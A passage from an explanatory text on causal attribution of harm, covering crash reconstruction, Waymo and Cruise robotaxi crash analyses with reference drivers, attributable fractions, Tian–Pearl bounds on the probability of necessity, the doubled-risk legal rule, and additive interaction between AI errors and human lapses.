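Because *g* is a net figure, a negative value does not rule out interaction harm from needless braking.

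## Cause in a single crash: what would have happened otherwise

The methods so far estimate how dangerous a type of driver is across many crashes. For a single crash, investigators ask whether it would have happened if somebody had driven differently. Cars obey simple physics, so investigators can often calculate the answer. They infer speeds, distances and reaction times from the evidence, change one of them, and recalculate the crash with everything else unchanged.

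### From skid marks to counterfactuals

Much of the first step depends on the braking equation:

**Braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)**

Suppose a car skidded 20 metres before it stopped. If it slowed by 7 metres per second every second, it was travelling at 60 km/h when the skid began. But deceleration depends on the road surface. The same skid mark could mean a starting speed of 48 km/h on worn, polished asphalt, or 71 km/h on new concrete.

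To work out what would have happened at a different speed, the investigator also needs the distance the car covers before the brakes come on, which is speed multiplied by reaction time. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 50 metres ahead of a car doing 80 km/h in a 60 km/h zone, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The car travels 33 metres before it starts to slow, and hits the pedestrian at 58 km/h. At 60 km/h it would have stopped within 45 metres, so the speeding was a but-for cause of the collision.

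If the pedestrian had stepped out only 40 metres ahead, a driver obeying the limit would still have hit them, but at 30 km/h instead of 72. The speeding would then have made the collision much worse without being a but-for cause of it.

### Eight pedestrian collisions

Evidence from a real crash seldom fixes every quantity in the calculation. *Using Bayesian Networks to Identify the Causal Effect of Speeding* (Davis, 2001) therefore gave each unknown a range, such as 0.5 to 2.5 seconds for reaction time. A computer then drew thousands of combinations that fitted the skid marks, the distance the pedestrian was thrown and the severity of the injuries. For each combination, it reset the car's speed to the limit and checked whether the car would have stopped in time.

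The share of combinations in which it stops is the probability of necessity, the probability that a harm that did occur would not have occurred without a given factor. Researchers can also try to estimate this from group data, but Davis had physical evidence about each collision. All eight took place on roads with a 60 km/h limit. The last two columns give the impact speed at 60 km/h according to two simpler methods, which use one value for each unknown:

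| Collision | Probability the driver was speeding | Probability that obeying the limit would have prevented it | Impact speed, midpoint values (km/h) | Impact speed, original investigators' values (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 45% | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 90% | 76% | stops in time | stops in time |
| 3 | 87% | 65% | stops in time | 8 |
| 4 | 64% | 43% | 26 | 30 |
| 5 | 63% | 55% | 14 | 14 |
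| 6 | 42% | 29% | 21 | 21 |
| 7 | 91% | 63% | stops in time | 11 |
| 8 | 9% | 3% | 29 | 29 |

In collision 2 the driver was probably speeding, and keeping to the limit would probably have prevented the collision. In collision 8 the driver was probably within the limit, so enforcing it would almost certainly have made no difference. The probability that speeding was a but-for cause of a collision is always lower than the probability that the driver was speeding, because some speeding drivers would have hit the pedestrian even at the limit. In collision 7, for example, the driver was almost certainly speeding, but there is more than a one-in-three chance that the collision would have happened anyway.

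The percentages in the third column add up to 379, so obeying the limit would have prevented about 3.8 of the eight collisions. The simpler methods give 3 and 1 because they count each collision as either prevented or not. The 3.8 figure is an average, and if the eight collisions are independent, the true number could plausibly be anything from 1 to 6.

The estimates also depend on the starting ranges. Davis allowed any initial speed from 18 to 180 km/h and treated them all as equally likely, which makes a driver 74 per cent likely to be speeding before anyone looks at the evidence. But the average speed of other traffic was about 60 km/h. Starting from the speeds people actually drove would probably have lowered the estimates in cases where the physical evidence was weak.

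Adding up reconstructed crashes has a more general limit. The sample contains only crashes that happened, so rerunning them with a change can show which ones it would have prevented but not which new ones it would have caused. *Crash reconstruction and crash modification factors* (2014) shows that the share of crashes that remain after the change is therefore a lower bound on the true ratio of crashes with the change to crashes without it. The bound is exact if the change can only prevent crashes, which is a reasonable assumption for slower driving but a poor one for replacing the driver with software.

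### A slow driver further ahead

In a chain of cars, a crash might have been avoided if a driver who was not in it had behaved differently. In *Collective responsibility for freeway rear-ending accidents*, Davis and Swenson (2006) studied three rear-end collisions filmed on a freeway. They measured the movements of the colliding cars and of several cars in front, then simulated what would have happened if particular drivers had acted differently.

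In all three cases, the drivers who collided had been following too closely, and this was a probable cause of the collision. But in each case, at least one driver further ahead had probably taken longer to react than the time gap to the car in front. If that driver's reaction time had equaled the gap, the collision probably would not have happened.

The reason is the same as in the braking example. When two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the second stops in time only if its driver reacts within the time gap between them. A driver who reacts more slowly has to brake harder than the car in front to avoid hitting it. The next driver then has a harder stop to match, and the braking required increases down the line until someone can't brake hard enough.

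Davis, in *Indirect Clinical Evidence of Driver Inattention as a Cause of Crashes*, gives figures for a crash in which the seventh car hit the sixth:

| Car | Driver's reaction time (seconds) | Deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| 7 | 1.65 | 6.2 |

The seventh driver reacted in a normal time and braked harder than anyone else. The third driver took 4.2 seconds to react. When Davis reran the crash with that reaction time cut to 2 seconds, the seventh driver needed to brake at only 3.7 m/s² to stop in time, well below the actual 6.2 m/s².

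Another crash fits the usual idea of fault better. The last driver took 3.2 seconds to react, and would very probably have avoided hitting the car in front by reacting in 2 seconds.

These simulations change one driver's reaction and keep everyone else's the same, which is not quite realistic. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016), an analysis of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes, found that how drivers braked depended strongly on how urgent the situation was. If the third driver had braked earlier, the drivers behind might have faced a gentler stop and responded less sharply. In the seven-car crash, the margin is wide enough that this probably doesn't matter.

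A police officer applying the rule against following too closely would fault the seventh driver and might never learn about the third. The rule is defensible because drivers can control the gap in front of them but not the reactions of strangers several cars ahead. But it gives an incomplete account of the cause, because the seventh driver's short gap and the third driver's slow reaction were both probably but-for causes, even though the third driver was not in the collision.

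Methods that count drivers in crashes cannot include the third driver. If a driverless car in that position braked late or harder than necessary, it could contribute to collisions several cars back without appearing in the crash records. It could also prevent collisions behind it by leaving a long gap and braking early, and the records would not show that either.

### Replaying fatal crashes with software at the wheel

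Developers of automated cars use the same steps but replace the whole driver rather than changing only a speed or reaction time. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, started with the fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, where the company ran its taxi service. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing what the reconstructions were for. The researchers then ran 91 simulations of 72 crashes, each with Waymo's software in place of one driver.

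The initiator is the road user whose unexpected move led to the crash, and the responder is the other road user. These roles are separate from legal fault. In the initiator's place, Waymo's software avoided all 52 crashes. As responder, it avoided 32 of 39 and reduced the risk of serious injury in another 4. In the remaining 3, another vehicle ran into it from behind, much as in the original crash.

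The perfect score for initiators shows only that the software doesn't repeat fatal human mistakes. The software approached each scene in its own way, so it didn't speed or run the red light that the human had run, and without the initiator's mistake there was usually no crash to avoid. The score can't show how often the software would make mistakes of its own, such as stopping for a plastic bag, because no human crash in Chandler began that way.

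*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports simulations of what Waymo's test cars would have done if their human drivers had not switched off the automation. It lists 47 contacts over 6.1 million miles in 2019, 18 real and 29 simulated. Counting only the real contacts would have credited the software with avoiding crashes that the human drivers had prevented.

### The always-attentive driver

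Many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired, according to the police, so doing better than them is a modest achievement. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) therefore added a reference driver in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, which Waymo first released in 2022. The analyst puts this imagined driver in place of the real one to judge whether a crash was avoidable.

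Waymo's reference driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It is never drunk or tired and never looks away from the danger. Its reaction time comes from data on human drivers who were watching the road, and it can brake, or brake and swerve, about as hard as people do in near-crashes. The researchers acknowledge that no such driver exists, since people are not always attentive.

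In the 16 simulated conflicts that called for emergency action, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON, a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver, prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent and NIEON by 84 per cent. A difference of two collisions, both at intersections, is thin evidence for a general ranking. But the software did better in all six crashes that NIEON failed to prevent, mainly because it responded earlier.

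The comparison starts only once the danger has appeared. Until then, NIEON follows the path and speed that Waymo's software chose, so its result depends partly on how cautiously the software was driving. In one simulation, NIEON had a slightly higher injury risk than the human driver in the original crash. That driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while NIEON approached at the limit, as the software had.

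The test can also be made more or less strict. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), changing one number in the reaction-time model is much like choosing a different percentile of the human population. Whoever sets that number partly decides which crashes count as avoidable.

### One crash, several reference drivers

Judgments about a crash depend heavily on the alternative it is compared with. In Santa Monica, a Waymo braked from about 17 mph to just under 6 before hitting a child. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, so the software did well by that comparison.

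Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, objected in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026) that the comparison ignores what the car should have done before the child became visible. He would compare the car with a careful and competent driver, who slows down on seeing double-parked cars, a crossing guard and other children at school drop-off time. The car was within the law. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), it was in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one.

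The braking equation shows roughly how much a slower approach would have helped. The same braking over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking would have stopped a car that started at just under 16 mph within that distance. At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, the Waymo would probably not have hit the child.

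For the attentive human in Waymo's model, braking reduces the square of the speed by only 17² − 14² = 93, so that driver would have had to approach at about 10 mph to stop in time. The speed could have been slightly higher because a slower car covers less ground before braking starts. The calculation assumes the child would have been in the same place, but a slower car would have arrived later.

| Driver in the Waymo's place | Approach speed | Likely outcome |
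|---|---|---|
| Waymo's software | 17 mph | Hits the child at just under 6 mph |
| Inattentive human who brakes too late | 17 mph | Hits the child at up to 17 mph |
| Always-attentive human | 17 mph | Hits the child at about 14 mph |
| Careful human who slows for the school | 10 mph or less | Probably stops in time |

The same crash can therefore count as a success or a failure for the software, depending on the standard used, and the physics of the crash doesn't determine which standard to use. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter article that favours automated driving, examines the case for different standards. As with crash rates, the average driver is the right comparison for deciding whether to let the car replace today's drivers. But that standard would excuse careless behaviour around children if the overall record was good.

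An always-attentive driver is a stricter standard, and a computer can apply it identically to thousands of scenarios. It is useful to engineers because it separates the quality of an emergency response from everything that led up to it. That separation is less useful to a victim, since a quick response may only make up for a poor decision a few seconds earlier. As Koopman told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026), young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

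The argument for holding robotaxis to the standard of a careful driver is that they carry paying passengers, and people already expect more of a bus driver than of an ordinary motorist. The main objection is that, with hindsight, somebody can say after any crash that a careful driver would have gone more slowly, so the car could be blamed every time unless the standard is defined in advance. Changing Lanes replies that the warning signs in Santa Monica were obvious beforehand, and suggests fixed rules for places such as school zones, with more room for judgement elsewhere. That seems right for this crash. An investigator judging whether the car was driven well enough has to include the approach, since slowing down would have been easiest then.

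Regulators face the same choice. United Nations Regulation 157, approved in 2021, covers systems that take over lane keeping from the driver. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation separates preventable from unpreventable collisions by simulating a "skilled and attentive human driver". The regulation offers two models of such a driver, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), so a collision could be preventable under one but not the other.

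In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, a reference driver developed with the Delft University of Technology. Unlike NIEON, ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids getting into an emergency. In principle, an analyst could use it to test Koopman's objection by starting the Santa Monica simulation before the child appeared.

Waymo has a stake in the result. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes the model behind ReD and discloses that four of its authors worked for Waymo and that the company funded part of the university's research. Waymo has released the model's code for non-commercial research, so outsiders can check it, but they would still need the car's recordings to reconstruct a particular crash.

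### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in the road. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and later fled. The impact sent her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car hit her at nearly 19 mph and ran over her. The car stopped, then almost immediately started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

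In an investigation published by Cruise (2024), the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that company leaders had been "fixated" on correcting reports that their car, not the Nissan, caused the accident. The firm correctly observed that the accident would not have happened but for the Nissan's driver. This doesn't rule out the Cruise car as another but-for cause.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) gives a timeline based on that report and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The woman entered the Cruise car's lane about 21 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. If the car had braked at that moment, it would have missed her, but it didn't send a braking command for another half second. The delay was therefore a but-for cause of the second impact.

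A human reacting at the same moment would have done no better. Davis cites an average reaction time of about 1.1 seconds in surprise braking tests, and a car at that speed would have hit the pedestrian before then. A human reference driver who responds only to a person in the lane ahead therefore could not have avoided the Cruise car's first contact with her.

But there was an earlier warning. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, in full view of the Cruise car's cameras. The Cruise car covered about 23 metres in that time. A driver who saw that first impact, took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have stopped in about 16 metres. Exponent accepted that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved. The Cruise car's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a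 possible collision between them.

The choice of reference driver hardly matters for the dragging. The car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car began moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Exponent concluded that an alert human would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

| What changes | Does the Cruise car hit her? | Does it drag her? |
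|---|---|---|
| The Nissan never hits her | No | No |
| The Cruise car brakes as soon as she enters its lane | No | No |
| An attentive human responds to the Nissan's collision | Probably not | No |
| An attentive human responds only when she enters the lane | Yes | No |
| The Cruise car stays where it first stopped | Yes | No |

The table shows why naming either the Nissan or the Cruise car as the sole cause is a poor summary. The Nissan's driver was a but-for cause of everything that followed. The Cruise car's late braking was a but-for cause of the second impact, and its pulling over was a but-for cause of the dragging. That last cause was the easiest to remove. Cruise recalled its software a month later because of it, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that waiting for a remote worker's approval before moving could have prevented the dragging.

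Reconstruction shows the sequence of events more clearly than it shows which event caused each of her injuries. IIHS writes only that the dragging "likely further injured" her. Tracing each injury to the Nissan, the second impact or the dragging would require medical evidence, and even that might not be enough. If being run over and being dragged were each sufficient to cause the same injury, removing either one alone would not have prevented it. This problem is known as overdetermination.

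## From group rates to the cause of one harm

Investigators can reconstruct a car crash from skid marks, damage and recordings. There may be no similar evidence when a patient falls ill after a doctor used an AI tool. The best evidence is then often a comparison between groups of patients, but it is hard to tell how much that comparison shows about one person.

### The attributable fraction

Suppose that a hospital assigns patients at random, so that doctors treat 1,000 with the help of an AI tool and 1,000 without it. In the tool group 30 patients come to harm, compared with 10 in the other group, so the relative risk (RR) is 3. Without the tool, the first group would have had about 10 harmed patients, which makes 20 of its 30 an excess. The attributable fraction is the excess as a share of all the cases in the exposed group:

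**Attributable fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR**

Here it is two-thirds, but that alone does not justify inferring a two-thirds probability that the tool caused the harm to any one of the 30 patients. StatsChat's *How many crashes are caused by alcohol?* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, makes this kind of inference for drink-driving. It cites an American estimate that a blood alcohol level of 0.10 per cent multiplies the risk of a crash by 3.79, and concludes that alcohol causes about three-quarters of the crashes at that level. *Causality and Association* (2007) likewise equates a relative risk of 5 with a probability of 0.8 that a case is due to the exposure.

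Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that the step is valid under two premises, which they say writers on attribution rarely state. One is that there is no confounding. In the earlier example of the frail patients, confounding alone produced a relative risk of 2, which would give a harmless tool an attributable fraction of 50 per cent. Random assignment deals with confounding.

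The other premise is that the exposure never prevents the harm in anyone. If a tool saves some patients and injures others, the rescues lower the total harm in the tool group, which hides some of the injuries. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it makes the groups alike but doesn't reveal what would have happened to each patient in the other group. The premise may be reasonable for a poison, but it is an odd assumption for a tool that hospitals buy to prevent errors.

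### Excess cases and caused cases

Even an exposure that never prevents harm can cause more cases than the excess over the normal number. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of military personnel exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 would have been normal. The excess is 6 cases, or 25 per cent of the total.

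The radiation may have caused six new cancers and had no effect on the other 18 people who fell ill. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years. The six people who fell ill in the last five years of the study would otherwise have fallen ill after it ended, so the excess would still be six, but the radiation would have contributed to all 24 illnesses and every victim would have lost five healthy years. The share of cases it caused is 25 per cent on the first account and 100 per cent on the second. Because both accounts give the same totals, a larger study could not show which is correct without strong biological assumptions.

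The size of the excess also depends on how long researchers follow the group. Greenland and Robins give the extreme case of Americans born in 1860 who developed rabies. The disease killed all of them, but over 120 years it caused no excess deaths, because they would all have died by then anyway.

This matters less for crashes, since a driver who avoids a collision today is not bound to have one next week. It could matter a great deal for the patient with weak kidneys in the prescribing example. If the kidneys would have failed within three years anyway and the double dose destroys them at once, a five-year study that counts kidney failures would show no excess.

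### Bounds on the probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl worked out what group data can show without the premise that the exposure never prevents harm. They wanted the probability of necessity, which here is the chance that the exposure was a but-for cause of a given harm. If there is no confounding, it lies between two limits:

**Lower limit = 1 − 1 ÷ RR, or 0 if that is negative**

**Upper limit = chance of no harm without the exposure ÷ chance of harm with it, or 1 if that is smaller**

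The lower limit is the attributable fraction under another name. For the hospital with a relative risk of 3, it is 1 − ⅓, or 67 per cent. The upper limit is 1, because 0.99 ÷ 0.03 is far above 1. So the probability that the tool caused a given patient's harm is somewhere between 67 and 100 per cent. The same trial result could arise in any of these ways:

| Harms the tool prevents | Patients harmed either way | Harmed only with the tool | Harmed only without it | Share of the 30 harms that the tool caused |
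|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 0 | 67% |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 100% |

Every row has 30 harmed patients with the tool and 10 without it, so the trial can't show which row is right. The upper limit falls below 100 per cent only when harm is common. For example, risks of 90 and 30 per cent also give a relative risk of 3, but the range is 67 to 78 per cent.

*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* discusses the real example of benfluorex, a drug that French doctors prescribed for diabetes. A study of more than a million diabetic patients found that those who took it had 3.1 times the risk of a hospital stay for heart valve disease (95 per cent confidence interval 2.4 to 4.0). If confounding played no part, the probability that the drug was responsible for a given user's hospital stay is at least 68 per cent. Given the confidence interval, this lower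 limit could be anything from 58 to 75 per cent.

### The doubled-risk rule

In an American civil case, the claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. When the relative risk is above 2, the attributable fraction is above a half. Green and colleagues explained in 2011 that some courts have therefore accepted a doubled risk as enough for a jury to find that an exposure caused one person's disease, and that some have required it. A new edition of their manual for judges came out in December 2025. Tortini found in a 2026 legal blog post, *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*, that the new epidemiology chapter keeps much of the old one.

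The rule is attractive because it replaces a question nobody can answer directly with simple counting. Tortini's *Small Relative Risks and Causation (General & Specific)* illustrates this with an urn. If researchers expected 100 cases of a disease and found 200, half are excess, and attributing any one case to the exposure is no better than a coin toss. If they found more than 200, the odds favour the claimant.

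The rule is sound when used in the claimant's favour, as long as the study is free of confounding and the claimant resembles the people in it. A relative risk above 2 then means the probability that the exposure caused the harm is above 50 per cent, and Tian and Pearl call the practice conservative. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, stress that a relative risk below 2 does not show that the exposure probably wasn't the cause. With a relative risk of 1.5, for example, the probability is at least 33 per cent and could be as high as 100.

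Critics also doubt that one threshold, a relative risk of 2, can fit every claimant. In *The Swine Flu Vaccine and Guillain-Barré Syndrome*, Freedman and Stark (1999) examined the rule using a vaccine that people blamed for a nerve disorder. They argued that individual differences matter, as well as bias and confounding. Green and colleagues give the example of a disease in which genetics accounts for half of the cases that occur without the exposure, and a claimant whose test rules out the genetic cause. With a relative risk of 1.5, an exposed group has 150 cases for every 100 expected. Removing the 50 genetic cases leaves 100, of which 50 are excess, so any relative risk above 1.5 is enough for this claimant. One federal court wrote that a relative risk of 2 is "not so much a password to a finding of causation" as something to weigh with the rest of the evidence.

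Tortini, one of the defenders, grants that an average may hide a high-risk subgroup, but replies that the claimant has the burden of proof and that researchers can study the subgroup separately. This is a good answer when somebody can identify the subgroup, but a weaker one in the leukaemia example, where no count of cases could show which account is true. The burden of proof then determines who loses the lawsuit, but a claimant's failure to meet it is not evidence that the radiation was harmless.

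The rule is also all or nothing. A company whose product has a relative risk of 2.1 may have to compensate every victim of the disease, while a company whose product has a relative risk of 1.9 may pay nobody. Greenland and Robins discuss a proposal to instead pay each claimant a share of full damages equal to the attributable fraction. In the leukaemia example, each of the 24 would get a quarter of full damages, which is too little if the radiation harmed them all.

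### When AI prevents some crashes and causes others

The insurance institute's rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for driverless Waymos and 4.06 for human drivers give a relative risk of 0.32, which makes the attributable fraction −2.2. A probability can't be negative, so the fraction clearly no longer measures one. Tian and Pearl's limits give a range from 0 to 100 per cent. Over 100 million miles, with the roads and traffic assumed to be the same for both, all of these are possible:

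| Crashes that happen with either driver | Only with the driverless car | Only with a human driver | Share of the driverless cars' 128 crashes that a human would have avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0 | 278 | 0% |
| 64 | 64 | 342 | 50% |
| 0 | 128 | 406 | 100% |

In every row, the driverless cars have 278 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had. In the top row, they only prevent crashes, so a human would also have had all 128 of theirs. In the bottom row, a human would have avoided all 128 but had 406 different ones. Neither extreme is believable. The bottom row is implausible because a car waiting at a red light gets hit whoever is driving it, and the top row because few people would brake hard for a plastic bag, as a driverless car might. But we can't rule out either extreme from the two rates alone, without knowing something about particular crashes.

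The premise that the exposure never prevents harm fails badly here, since preventing crashes is the main argument for driverless cars. The software can still cause a particular crash even if the fleet's average crash rate is lower. A court that required proof of a doubled risk would dismiss every claim against such a fleet, including one by the injured passenger in the braking example, even though the needless braking was a but-for cause. Proof that the software caused one crash would not refute the lower rate. Even if it caused all 128, replacing human drivers would still have prevented a net 278 crashes.

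A low total can hide a rare harm in medicine too. Dawid and Musio recall that some countries paused AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine in March 2021 after a few recipients developed blood clots. Clots were less common among vaccinated people than in the general population, so attention turned to a rare type of clot in the brain. Dawid and Musio saw no evidence at the time that the vaccine caused these clots either, but in April the European Medicines Agency listed rare clots with low blood platelets as a possible side effect.

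The rates are still enough for some purposes, which is why it is useful to separate the effects of causes from the causes of effects. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* gives the example of Ann, who has a headache. In an imagined trial, 30 per cent of headaches go away within half an hour with aspirin and 12 per cent without it. If Ann is deciding whether to take aspirin, those two figures are all she needs from the trial. If she has already taken it and recovered, she can learn from the trial only that the probability that the aspirin was the reason is between 60 and 100 per cent.

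A regulator deciding whether to allow driverless cars is in Ann's position before she takes the aspirin. Going from 406 crashes to 128 is a large gain whichever row of the table is true. A court hearing an injured passenger's claim is in Ann's position afterwards, and it matters a great deal to the court which row is true.

### Evidence that narrows the range

Splitting the data by type of patient can raise the lower limit. Suppose a randomised trial finds that an AI tool makes no difference overall, because it catches some of doctors' mistakes but gives bad advice about weak kidneys:

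| Patients | Harmed with the tool | Harmed without it | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak kidneys | 15 of 500 | 5 of 500 | 67% |
| Others | 5 of 500 | 15 of 500 | 0% |
| All | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 0% |

For a harmed patient with weak kidneys, the probability that the tool caused the harm is at least 67 per cent, although the overall relative risk is 1. Splitting the data by kidney function also raises the lower limit when nobody knows whether a harmed patient had weak kidneys. The tool caused at least 10 of the 20 harms in the tool group, so the lower limit for such a patient is 50 per cent instead of 0. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived narrower limits from this kind of data.

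Researchers can also combine an experiment with records of people who chose for themselves. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In the experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, an attributable fraction of 12.5 per cent. Among patients free to choose, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. At the experiment's rate of 14 per 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died already account for that number, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability that it killed them is 100 per cent.

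Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the figures, and real data would rarely give such a neat answer. But a hospital could use the same approach by combining a randomised trial of an AI tool with records of when doctors chose to use it. The trial patients would have to be representative of the patients in the records.

Knowing how an exposure works can lower the upper limit. Dawid and Musio consider an exposure that can act only through one intermediate step, which for the prescribing tool is the dose the doctor orders. Data on how often the tool changes the dose, and how often each dose does harm, reduce the upper limit but not the lower one. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) finds that even incomplete knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the range. Records of the case itself can narrow it further. If a log shows that the doctor ordered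 the dose before opening the tool, the tool cannot have caused the harm through the dose.

For driverless cars, the most useful evidence is probably reconstruction of individual crashes. Waymo's cars were stationary in 28 of the 64 crashes used to calculate the rate of 1.28. If reconstructions showed that a human driver would have been stopped in the same place and hit in all 28, then a human would have avoided at most 36 of the 64 crashes, or 56 per cent. If they also showed that needless braking caused four of the others, a human would have avoided at least those four, or 6 per cent.

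## Interaction: harm that needs both the AI and the human

The probability that an AI tool caused a patient's harm accounts for only one factor. In the prescribing example, the harm also required the doctor to skip a check, and the probability that this lapse caused the harm could be just as high. Epidemiologists have a similar problem with smoking and asbestos, which together cause much more lung cancer than their separate effects would suggest. Their methods for measuring such combinations also work for AI errors and human lapses.

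### Sufficient causes

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a sufficient cause as a set of conditions that together make an outcome inevitable, and call each condition in the set a component cause. In the prescribing example, the tool's double dose, the unread kidney results and the patient's weak kidneys are components of one sufficient cause. If any one of them were missing, the patient would not be harmed in this way.

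Other sets of conditions could harm the same patient. Some include only the tool's error or only the doctor's, and some include neither, as when a patient reacts badly to the right dose. Interaction harm comes from a sufficient cause that includes both the AI's error and the human's.

The danger of an AI error therefore depends on how often people act in ways that let it cause harm. Suppose wrong advice harms 3 per cent of patients when the doctor checks it and 20 per cent when the doctor doesn't. In a hospital where 5 per cent of doctors skip the check, the average risk of harm from wrong advice is about 4 per cent. With the same tool, the risk is 11.5 per cent in a hospital where half of them skip it.

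### Measuring the combination

Suppose that a hospital knows, for every prescription, whether the tool was right and whether the doctor checked it. The percentages of patients who come to harm are:

| | Doctor checks | Doctor skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 1% | 2% |
| **AI wrong** | 3% | 20% |

Call these risks *R*₀₀, *R*₀₁, *R*₁₀ and *R*₁₁, where the first digit is 1 if the AI erred and the second is 1 if the human lapsed. The additive measure of interaction is:

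**Interaction = R₁₁ − R₁₀ − R₀₁ + R₀₀**

Here the interaction is 20 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 16 percentage points. The extra term *g* for crashes between AI cars and human drivers expressed the same idea.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses this measure to split the joint effect of two factors into three parts. The risk is 1 per cent with neither error and 20 per cent with both, an excess of 19 percentage points. The AI error alone adds 2 points (3 − 1) and the human lapse alone adds 1 (2 − 1). The remaining 16 points, or 84 per cent of the excess, arise only when both errors occur together.

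Correcting either error removes all 16 points. If the AI had been right in these cases, the risk would have fallen from 20 to 2 per cent, and if the doctor had checked, it would have fallen to 3 per cent. Those reductions of 18 and 17 points add up to 35, far more than 19, because both include the same 16. These figures don't determine how to divide the 16 points between the tool and the doctor.

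### Adding or multiplying

The split assumes that separate effects should add up. A researcher could instead expect them to multiply. In the hospital, the AI error alone triples the risk and the lapse alone doubles it, so on that view both together should raise it sixfold. The choice can decide whether there is any interaction to report:

| Risk with both errors | Interaction when effects add | Actual risk ÷ risk expected when effects multiply |
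|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 0.67 |
| 6% | 2 points | 1 (none) |
| 20% | 16 points | 3.3 |

VanderWeele and Knol point out that if both factors have an effect, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. The interaction can be positive on one scale and negative on the other. In the lung cancer data they use, the risk was 0.11 per cent with neither exposure, 0.67 per cent with asbestos alone, 0.95 per cent with smoking alone and 4.5 per cent with both. The combined risk was about 3 percentage points higher than expected if the separate effects added, but only 0.78 times the risk expected if they multiplied.

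The additive scale is better for attributing harm because it measures how many people are harmed. In the middle row of the table, where both errors together give a risk of 6 per cent, making doctors check halves the risk whether the AI is right or wrong. But per 1,000 prescriptions, it prevents 10 harms where the AI is right and 30 where it is wrong, so a hospital that can add only some checks should add them where the tool is most likely to err. Even so, the figure of "84 per cent of the excess" depends on using the additive scale. Someone who expected the risks to multiply would have predicted 6 per cent, leaving only 14 points unexplained.

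### Whether any patient needed both errors

A positive interaction describes a group, and it doesn't always mean that there was a patient whose harm required both errors. Each patient would either come to harm or not in each of the four cells of the hospital table, which gives 16 possible patterns. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, recount how epidemiologists worked through these patterns to separate causal interaction from purely statistical interaction. In the strictest sense, interaction harm is the pattern in which the patient comes to harm only in the cell with both errors.

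VanderWeele and Knol give a test for this, which applies if the effects of both errors are free of confounding. It subtracts the other three risks from the joint risk, which here gives 20 − 3 − 2 − 1 = 14. At most 6 of the 20 harmed patients could have been harmed with only one error or neither, so for at least 14 the harm required both. The test is inconclusive when the result is zero or less. With a joint risk of 5 per cent, for example, the additive interaction would still be positive, at 1 point, but there might be no patient whose harm required both errors.

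A weaker test, in which any positive interaction is enough, is valid if neither error ever protects anyone. That assumption is plausible for smoking and lung cancer but less plausible here, since a glaring AI error might make a doctor read the whole record and find an unrelated problem.

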